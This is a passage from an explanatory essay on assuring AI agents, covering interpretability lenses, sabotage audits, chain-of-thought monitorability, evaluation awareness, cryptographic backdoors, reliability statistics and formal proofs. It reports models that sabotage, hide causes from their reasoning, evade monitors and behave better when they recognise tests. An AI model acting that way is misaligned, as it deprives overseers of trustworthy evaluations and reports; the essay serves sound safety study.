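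It is hard to tell how much of the findings in these case studies came from the activations. Most of the studies don't include a comparison with someone who read only the transcript and might have reached the same conclusion. The claims also tend to imply a cause. If a card reports that a model thought it was legitimate to work around its permissions, readers will assume that the model would have stopped if it had thought otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating such causal claims as only suggestive until an experiment supports them.

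Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, offer a newer tool along with experiments of this kind. Their Jacobian lens looks for concepts that a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does. For each layer ℓ, the researchers work out how a tiny change in the activation h would change the activations in the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J. To read an activation, they compute

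lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the model's own final step for scoring words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words at the top of the list are the ones that this activation, on average, makes the model more likely to write at some point. The logit lens skips J, which is why it produces nonsense in earlier layers, where the model stores information in a different form.

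When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" that weren't in the model's output. In a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, much like the one in the auditing game, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

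The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional" during some evaluations, a sign that the model had recognised a test. When Gurnee and colleagues removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it hadn't before. This is evidence that the representations affected the model's behaviour and weren't just correlated with it. It may be the most useful result for auditors, because it suggests that some good behaviour in tests depends on the model recognising the test.

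In its basic form, the lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues call it an imperfect tool that captures only part of its target. Outsiders can try it, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* gives a small example on an open model.

Auditors still find faults mainly by reading transcripts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who hadn't been told which model was which identified all five correctly within two hours.

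On its own, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but lost the evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher found it by reading the ones with the worst scores. The test was also easier than it might have been, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

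### Does the written reasoning reflect the computation?

Most current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text is easy to read, and companies rely on it heavily to monitor agents, but it may not match the computation that leads to an answer.

On hard problems, there is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to match how it reaches its answer. A model can do only so much computation before it produces the next token, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate steps and build on them. On an easier problem, it may reach the answer without needing written steps, so the text may have nothing to do with how it got there. In mid-2025, a paper with several co-authors from OpenAI called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor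 how AI thinks*.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning matches the causes of its answer by adding a hint to a question, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B." If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause. OpenAI used tests of this kind, among others, on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. A second model read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how much such a monitor could detect, compared with earlier models.

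Most of the decrease came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was often short or empty, and in several tests the gap with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, largely closed when the two wrote the same amount. The gap didn't close in two tests. In one of these, about health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of that opinion.

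Astra also needs less written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra can solve half of the maths problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. A monitor that reads reasoning therefore covers less of what Astra can do.

Astra also has much more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models a question and an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. Astra also sometimes evaded its monitors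 when OpenAI instructed it to.

These results don't show that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use. OpenAI says that in its tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign that Astra can conceal the working for a long problem inside unrelated text, so when a task requires written steps, those steps should still be readable. This reassurance will apply to fewer tasks if future models can do more without writing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. The company is investigating one such method, monitoring activations, although the results from Karvonen and colleagues suggest it won't easily replace reading the chain of thought.

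OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control increased. It is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise what the model wrote in its reasoning, and that the model's architecture didn't cause the increase. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times and so does more computation before each token. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several safety experts say they worry more about the precedent this architecture sets than about its effect on Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, argues that others might take the technique further even if OpenAI doesn't, and wants an industry standard for readable reasoning.

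OpenAI says it won't accept further losses beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models behave well, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

Customers see even less of the reasoning. If the hosting company rents a model like Astra, it may get only summaries of the reasoning, and in the institute's tests up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyber tasks, so the company can't rely on them to find out why an agent lowered a connection limit. It can still record every action the agent takes, and in OpenAI's sabotage tests, monitors that saw the actions caught much more than monitors that saw only the reasoning. But actions alone are poor evidence of intent, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one.

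## How much can tests and proofs establish?

The hosting company can count how often an agent's actions go wrong, even though they may not reveal its intentions. Suppose its agents make 30,000 changes in a row without breaking anything, and the company wants to tell its insurer how safe the next change is. It could also try to prove mathematically that certain kinds of harm can't happen. Engineers worked out most of the limits of both approaches decades ago, but AI models add a new one because they can recognise tests.

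### The rule of three

Suppose each change has the same unknown probability p of causing a failure, and no change affects another. As with the shop's checkout requests, the chance that n in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. For the highest value left, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

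p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had.

After 30,000 changes without a failure, the hosting company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 changes cause one. At 1,000 changes a day, that takes 30 days. The true rate may be far lower, or it could be close to the limit, which would mean a failure about every ten days. One failure during the count would raise the number of changes needed to about 47,000. A claim of fewer than one in a million would take 3 million changes without a failure, or just over eight years.

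### One failure in a billion hours

A well-known target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, since 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*). But by the rule of three, showing that one system meets the target would take 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

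Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use a slightly different target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years. These figures assume a constant failure rate, and they note that a changing rate would require even more testing.

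Repairing faults during the test doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to extrapolate the fall in the failure rate after each repair to the aviation target. Finding the last fault that had to be removed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. It takes this long because the common faults show up early, leaving those that rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Voting among separate versions doesn't avoid the problem either, because showing that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing.

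Systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly are an exception. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.3 years. The hosting company could test rare decisions this way, for example by simulating thousands of data-centre power cuts. But its agents take minutes to decide, so the gain would be much smaller.

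Somebody also has to judge whether each simulated decision was right. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the doubt was now whether people could trust the simulated environment and the program that judges the decisions.

### What earlier evidence can add

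An insurer may care less about the highest plausible failure rate than about the chance of getting through the next year. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculate this for an observer who starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of lasting a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 30 clean days, the hosting company therefore has an even chance of another 30 and only about an 8% chance of a clean year.

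They concede that nobody is quite so ignorant. The company knows who built its agents and how earlier versions performed, and an assessment should take this into account. But when the target is far longer than the test, the conclusion depends mostly on what the observer believed beforehand. In their example, a system must have an even chance of lasting a million hours, and it has run for 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude that it meets the target, an observer must have believed before the test that it had about a 46% chance of lasting a million hours.

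Such confidence could come from the maker's record. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, which leaves a chance of failure far above one in a billion. The calculation also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini say that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. This is a serious problem for AI models, since developers release new ones because they can do things the old ones couldn't.

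People have since credited Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. In 2011 they said they had not set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. The figure resembles a British nuclear guideline they had cited, under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs better protection must get it from a separate safety mechanism.

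### When 30,000 changes count for less

The rule of three relies on assumptions that an AI-managed system breaks all the time.

| What happened during the 30 days | What the count is worth | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every assumption held | 30,000 changes | 1 in 10,000 |
| The developer replaced the model after 16 days | 14,000 changes by the new model | 1 in 4,700 |
| The company's checks noticed only 60% of failures | 18,000 changes | 1 in 6,000 |
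| Agents made changes in batches of 100 similar ones | About 2,750 changes | 1 in 900 |
| No shop held a sale | Nothing about sales | No limit for sale days |

In a batch, 100 copies of one decision provide less evidence than 100 independent tests. If each batch contains m changes and r is the correlation between their outcomes, n changes provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. The table uses r = 0.1. If the outcomes in a batch were always identical, the 30,000 changes would provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones.

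Running a system through a quiet month shows only how it performs in quiet months. The connection limit of 200, for example, caused no failures until the sale. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it for another.

After a small edit to ordinary code, it may be reasonable for the company to keep its count rather than reset it to zero, because an engineer can see what the edit affects. Keeping the count after a small edit to a language model's playbook is harder to defend, given that one line about answer length made Claude Code worse at programming. Littlewood and Strigini are strict even about ordinary code in safety-critical systems, because there is no upper limit on the harm a bad repair can do.

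### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines the assumption that agents behave the same way in tests and in real use. Suppose the hosting company tries out a new agent on 30,000 simulated changes. The agent recognises 90% of them as tests and is careful with those, however it would behave in real use. Only the other 3,000 provide evidence about real use, so the company can claim only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the agent recognises every test, the company can't use the results to put any limit on the failure rate.

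Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

These scores depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, and all the models rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, which shows what they can do but not how often they consider the question unprompted. A model could also lie in its answer.

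Models rarely mention that they might be being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models. At least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness, yet a simple probe could distinguish tests from real use in the activations of all six. The two measures hardly agreed on individual prompts. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that Anthropic found unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness. So it isn't very reassuring that *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found stated awareness below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

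A model that recognises a test may still behave normally, but the evidence is mixed. When Apollo Research and OpenAI removed thoughts about being tested from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second experiment, inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. These findings could both be right, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that treats recognising a test and acting on that recognition as separate abilities that vary independently.

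Models also respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does.

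Li and colleagues want every safety test to come with a figure for how easily models recognise it as a test. Apollo Research advises evaluators to assume that models are always aware of being tested and that this awareness affects the results of any black-box test. It also asks for white-box tools, including versions of a model in which the developer has suppressed the internal signs of recognising a test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model so often said it was being tested. That was probably the honest decision, but it left the public without that evaluator's assessment of the model's alignment.

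Another response is to watch real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking." Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. The hosting company needs tests to find faults before customers do, and live samples to correct test results that are too optimistic.

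Evaluators also have little time to test models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio had four business days to test GPT-6 Astra before release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that evaluators can infer little from their results about settings they didn't test. He still thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue long-term goals.

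### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

A dishonest developer could plant a fault that only the developer can trigger. A model with such a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some backdoors escape every efficient test, provided that certain standard assumptions in cryptography hold. (An efficient test is one whose running time doesn't explode as the problem grows.)

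The general method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The developer adds a small signature checker to the model. If minor details of the input, such as the last digits of some numbers, form a valid signature, the checker changes the answer. Otherwise, the model answers as usual. A tester who found a single input on which the original and altered models differed would have forged a signature, which cryptographers believe nobody can do in a practical amount of time. A tester who had to guess 128 secret bits and ran a million tests a second for a year would have roughly one chance in 10²⁵ of succeeding.

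This method works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but it defeats only black-box tests. Someone who reads the model's code could notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues also hide a backdoor from people who have the complete model and its training data, but they prove this only for some simple kinds of model. In these models, the developer picks part of the network at random and trains the rest. To plant the backdoor, the developer picks the random part using a rigged source of random numbers that no efficient test can distinguish from a fair one. The proof doesn't cover large language models trained in the usual way.

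The result also doesn't imply that any existing model has a backdoor, or that auditors can't find a clumsy one. An undetectable backdoor may also be removable. Goldwasser and other colleagues later showed how to clean certain kinds of model without first finding out whether they contain a backdoor. But the 2022 paper does show that a customer who only sends inputs and reads outputs can never test a model thoroughly enough to trust a dishonest developer. The customer can still restrict what the model is able to do.

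### What a formal proof covers

A formal proof shows that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, including those nobody would think to test. A computer checks each step of the proof. The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory and what other programs may do. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the work.

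The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code. Designing and writing it took about two person-years. The proof took about 20, with 11 spent on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools and methods. Earlier testing and use had revealed 16 defects in the C code, and people working on the proof found another 144. At the rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, a proof for a system with a million lines would take more than 1,200 person-years.

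The proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the startup code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler for some processors. The proof also didn't cover how long operations take, which attackers can sometimes use to infer secrets.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini expected that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, though they thought no such problem existed yet. The proof of seL4 later came fairly close to that level of assurance. Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that no proof can show that the description matches the real world. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

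AI has begun to reduce the work of writing proofs. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave general-purpose language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, although the tasks differed between languages. Most of the programs were small. In 2026, Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib, a widely used program for compressing data, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

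It doesn't matter much whether the AI that wrote a proof is trustworthy, because a small conventional program checks the proof and rejects any invalid step. But people still have to read the specification carefully, even if they never read the proof. If it requires only that a program return a sorted list, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI that is trying hard to finish may write that program. People also have to know which code the specification doesn't cover. When the programmer Kiran Gopinathan ran Morrison's version of zlib on random inputs, he found a memory fault in the software that runs Lean programs and a way to crash a part of the program that nobody had proved correct.

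### Why nobody can prove a large model safe

Nobody can write the complete specification that a proof would need. "Never delete a customer's only backup" is easy to state mathematically, but "never deceive an engineer" is not, because whether a sentence deceives depends on what the engineer already believes.

The size of the models is a second obstacle. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of small networks that tell aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 internal units, and each unit can be on or off, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the atoms in the observable universe. The method rules out most combinations without checking them one by one, but some proofs still took many hours. Newer tools handle larger networks, mostly to prove narrow claims, such as that a slight change to an image won't change its label. A large language model has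 millions of units and applies them again for every token.

Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system for it. Language models are very far from meeting this condition, so it makes sense to verify other parts of the system instead.

### Never delete the last valid backup

Suppose the hosting company's agents can delete old backups to save space, but only by sending a request to a small program, the checker. The checker allows deleting a backup b only if some other backup c is valid. The company wants to prove that at least one valid backup will always exist.

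Assume there is a valid backup at the start. If the checker allows b to be deleted, then c is valid and still there afterwards. Creating a new backup doesn't remove an old one. So if there is a valid backup before a step, there is one after it, and therefore after any number of steps. This proof doesn't depend on how the AI model behaves, so the conclusion holds whether the agent is careful, confused or controlled by a backdoor.

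This safeguard can fail when two requests arrive together. Suppose only backups A and B are left, and one agent asks to delete A while another asks to delete B. The checker sees that B is valid and approves the deletion of A. Before A is deleted, the checker sees that A is still valid and approves the deletion of B. Both backups are then deleted. Amazon's automated directory updates failed because of a similar timing problem. To prevent this, the checker has to finish each deletion before it considers the next request, and the proof has to cover requests that arrive together.

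Even then, the proof leaves a good deal open.

| What the proof assumes | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| A "valid" backup can restore the shop | The file is intact, but the company has lost the key to decrypt it |
| A valid backup stays valid | The disk that holds the last copy fails the next day |
| Any valid backup is good enough | The one that remains is two years old |
| Only deletion destroys backups | An agent overwrites the file or cancels the storage contract |
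| Every deletion goes through the checker | A stolen password works directly on the storage system |
| The checker runs as written | The compiler or the hardware has a fault, or an agent has edited the checker |

The company can close some of these gaps with a stricter definition. It could count a backup as valid only if it is less than a day old and a test machine has restored the shop from it. But if the backup software then breaks for two days, no backup is valid, the checker blocks every deletion, and the disks may fill up. The proof covers only what must never happen, so the company also has to make sure the service can continue when the checker blocks a deletion.

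Despite these gaps, a checker can justify much stronger claims than testing alone. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini describe proof as evidence that a program may be perfect, rather than evidence that it fails at some low rate. Littlewood and John Rushby worked out how to combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose tests show that an agent tries to delete the last valid backup in fewer than 1 in 10,000 deletions, and engineers estimate a 1% chance that the checker has any flaw. Even if a flawed checker would approve every bad request, the chance of losing the last backup is below one in a million per deletion. Showing that by testing alone would take 3 million deletions. However, the 1% is a judgement, and multiplying the two numbers is justified only if the doubts about the agent and the checker are unrelated, which would not be the case if both could be relying on the same wrong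 definition of "valid".

### Who checks the tools?

The checker's source code may be short enough to read in an afternoon, but the computer runs the compiler's translation of it. Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* showed how a compiler could insert malicious code into the programs it compiles without leaving a trace in any source code.

Suppose an attacker changes a compiler so that whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code would notice. So the attacker adds a second change that makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it translates its own source code. The attacker then builds the compiler and deletes both changes from the source. The working compiler still contains them and passes them on to every later version that it builds. Thompson concluded that nobody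 can fully trust code they didn't write entirely themselves.

David A. Wheeler's reply, which he set out most fully in his 2009 dissertation, is diverse double-compiling. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler should behave exactly as the source specifies, though its machine code differs from the suspect's. The engineer then uses it to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and was used to compile itself from that source, the new result should match it bit for bit. If it doesn't, something in the suspect compiler didn't come from the source. To evade this check, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways.

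Reproducible builds apply a similar idea to ordinary software. Developers remove everything that makes two builds differ, such as the date and time, so that the same source always gives the same program. Many people can then build it on their own machines and compare the results. If an attacker has corrupted one machine, its result will differ from the others. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has worked on this for more than a decade.

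Both methods show only that a program matches its source, which may itself be malicious. In 2024 a developer noticed a backdoor in xz, another compression program. Part of the backdoor was hidden in test files in the official release, so everyone who built from that release could have produced the same corrupted program.

For an AI model, the weights correspond to the compiled program, and the training data and code correspond to the source. In principle, a second company could repeat the training and compare the weights. That would be enormously expensive, and rounding differences would prevent an exact match unless the developer had made the whole training process repeatable. An exact match would also establish less than it does for a compiler, because people can't work out how a model will behave by reading its training data.

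AI models now write much of the software that trains and checks other models, which makes Thompson's problem more pressing. The hosting company can't solve this problem for the model it rents, but it can mostly solve it for the backup checker. Engineers can read the checker's source code, build it with two unrelated compilers, compare how the two versions behave, and run the checker on a machine that the agents can't change.

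## How far can people rely on a system they do not understand?

An engineer can understand the hosting company's backup checker by reading its code for an afternoon, but nobody can understand the model that sends it requests this way. The company uses the model much as people take aspirin without knowing how it works. Philosophers disagree about when it is justified to rely on something without understanding it. The company also has the more practical worry that the engineers who should take over when the agents fail may understand a little less of the system every year.

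### Opaque to whom?

In 2009 the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know everything about it that matters for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if human nature makes it impossible for the person to know this. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that people may have no access to the steps, perhaps because a computer discards them too quickly, or may have every step but no time to check them all. A very simple program in machine code isn't opaque to somebody who knows the chip's circuits, since that person can justify each step.

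The shop's owner couldn't see the settings that limited connections to 200, but could have asked any engineer at the hosting company to look them up. The model's arithmetic is opaque to everyone, including the people who trained it, so the owner can't learn how it works by asking someone.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. They count a model as opaque in practice if its developer replaces it before anyone has time to review it. They call a system opaque in principle if no human can understand it, though sometimes this is only because nobody has worked out the mathematics yet. Opacity in principle may therefore be temporary, but a company that uses such a system today needs a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on understanding it.

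### Trust based on reliability

Durán and Formanek think reliability can give people a reason to trust a system they do not understand. They start from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge developed by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. It holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next cup is likely to be good too, but an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck.

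Goldman's theory doesn't require the drinker to show that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this for computer simulations, and they list four sources of evidence. Verification and validation check that a program solves the intended equations and that its results match the real world. Robustness analysis checks whether differently built models agree, as when researchers compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy. The other two are the history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak by itself. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. It defines an algorithm as reliable if it gives true outputs most of the time and its makers used such evidence in specifying, coding and maintaining it.

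Each source of evidence has to be reliable too. A simulation that depends on random numbers is unreliable if the program generating them is faulty, however carefully someone checked the rest. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

The theory is harder to apply to a language model than to a simulation. Nobody wrote down equations that the model should solve, so there is nothing to verify it against. Agreement between models is weaker evidence when models tend to make the same mistakes. That leaves validation, expert opinion and the track record, and a record has to be very long to rule out rare failures. Being right most of the time is also far too low a standard for deleting backups. A reliabilist can reply that the required reliability should rise with the stakes, which seems right. But for the most dangerous actions, the company would then need evidence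 that it can't collect.

Julian Newman, another philosopher, argues instead that opacity is a symptom of poor engineering, because well-built software consists of modules that people can check and correct. Durán and Formanek answer that good engineering also creates opacity, since programmers deliberately hide the details of one module from those who work on another. Newman's remedy can't help with a model's weights, which aren't divided into readable modules. It works much better for the tools, permissions and safety checks around the model, where a company can often avoid opacity if it is willing to pay for good design.

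### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use a model they can read when a decision can seriously harm someone. She objects to the common alternative of keeping the unreadable model and building a second one to explain it, which leaves an engineer looking for a fault with two models to debug. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which.

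Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. According to Rudin, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. She also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped her team more than the choice of algorithm did, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

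These examples use tables of data in which each column has a clear meaning. No three-rule model can match an agent that reads error logs and writes code. Rudin accepts that some field might need a completely unreadable model, although she hadn't come across one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. Running a large computer system with AI agents may well be such a field.

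Even so, the hosting company can follow her advice for part of the work. If an agent that nobody can understand proposes a connection limit, for example, the final decision can depend on a fixed, readable rule that rejects any number below the shop's past peak.

### Do people get an easier test?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that people apply a double standard to machines. They argue that people shouldn't demand a deeper kind of explanation from a machine than they accept from each other. A manager who asks an engineer why she lowered a limit, for example, accepts her reasons without asking how her brain produced them.

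One objection is that people know much more about each other than they learn from stated reasons. The manager has a mind like the engineer's and can guess when she will be tired or careless, whereas a model that writes excellent code may make a mistake no engineer would. A model may also repeat the same mistake in every company that rents it, while different engineers make different mistakes. The engineer can also lose her job over a mistake. Wood and Rebera say that an AI system can take over a person's task but never the responsibility for it.

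Zerilli and colleagues could reply that people also give reasons that didn't cause their decisions, and that organisations manage this without inspecting anyone's brain. This is a good argument against refusing to use a model until somebody can interpret its weights. But companies don't rely only on employees' explanations. They also limit what employees can do. A new engineer doesn't get the password to every database, and she may need a colleague's approval for dangerous changes. Treating agents like people would mean applying these limits to them too, and probably stricter ones because agents make so many changes.

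### Judgement as a limited supply

Wood and Rebera argue that people deciding whether to use an opaque system should, by default, not use it if a more predictable system or a human can do the work. They allow an exception because they treat judgement as a resource that runs down during the day and recovers with rest. A commander may hand some tasks to an opaque system if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for more important decisions. Their examples are mostly military, but they mean the argument to apply elsewhere.

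Suppose a military commander can handle the current threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens a second front. She could let a system launch interceptors against incoming missiles and make the other decisions herself. She has to know roughly what mistakes the system might make, and limit where and for how long it operates. A person who lacks that minimal knowledge shouldn't deploy it. Wood and Rebera compare a skilled user to an animal handler, who learns to notice small signs that something is wrong without knowing how the animal's brain works.

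One objection is that people will lose their skills. The reply is that anyone who follows the rule delegates only when necessary, and should therefore have used up almost all their judgement by the end of the day. This is the weakest part of the argument. Nobody can measure how much judgement a person has left, and tired people may be bad at estimating it. Anyone who uses it all up each day also has none left for an emergency that evening.

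The hosting company's agents make far more changes than its engineers can review. The engineers would run out of judgement every day, so a rule meant for exceptions would let them use agents every day. Wood and Rebera concede that they have no sure way to stop people from always delegating the same task and forgetting how to do it. Getting to know a system as one would an animal also takes time, which engineers don't have if the developer keeps replacing the model. Still, their idea is useful for deciding when engineers should make important choices. For example, the company could forbid anyone to widen the agents' powers at the end of a night shift.

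### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of lost skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators to deal with whatever the automation can't handle. The operators then do the job so rarely that they lose the skill they need when the automation fails. The cases left to them are also likely to be unusually difficult, because the automation handles the easy ones.

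Better automation makes this worse. Suppose the hosting company has 400 incidents a year and ten engineers. If agents resolve 90% of the incidents, 40 are left, and each engineer handles four a year. If agents resolve 99.5%, two are left, and each engineer handles one every five years. When an incident does need a person, the engineer on duty may never have dealt with anything like it.

AI may also prevent people from acquiring the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised experiment. InfoQ (2026) reports that 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them. Some completed two coding tasks with an AI assistant and the rest without one, and then they all took a quiz. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be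 due to chance.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, according to Anthropic, where the researchers work. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) adds that participants who delegated the work to the AI scored lowest. This is weaker evidence, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and the less able ones may have chosen to delegate.

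The experiment was small, and it measured how well people learned something new in a short time. It doesn't show that experienced engineers forget what they already know, which was Bainbridge's concern. But the hosting company will eventually have to replace its experienced engineers, and if the new ones have always worked with agents, they may never have learned to debug alone.

### Twice as much to review

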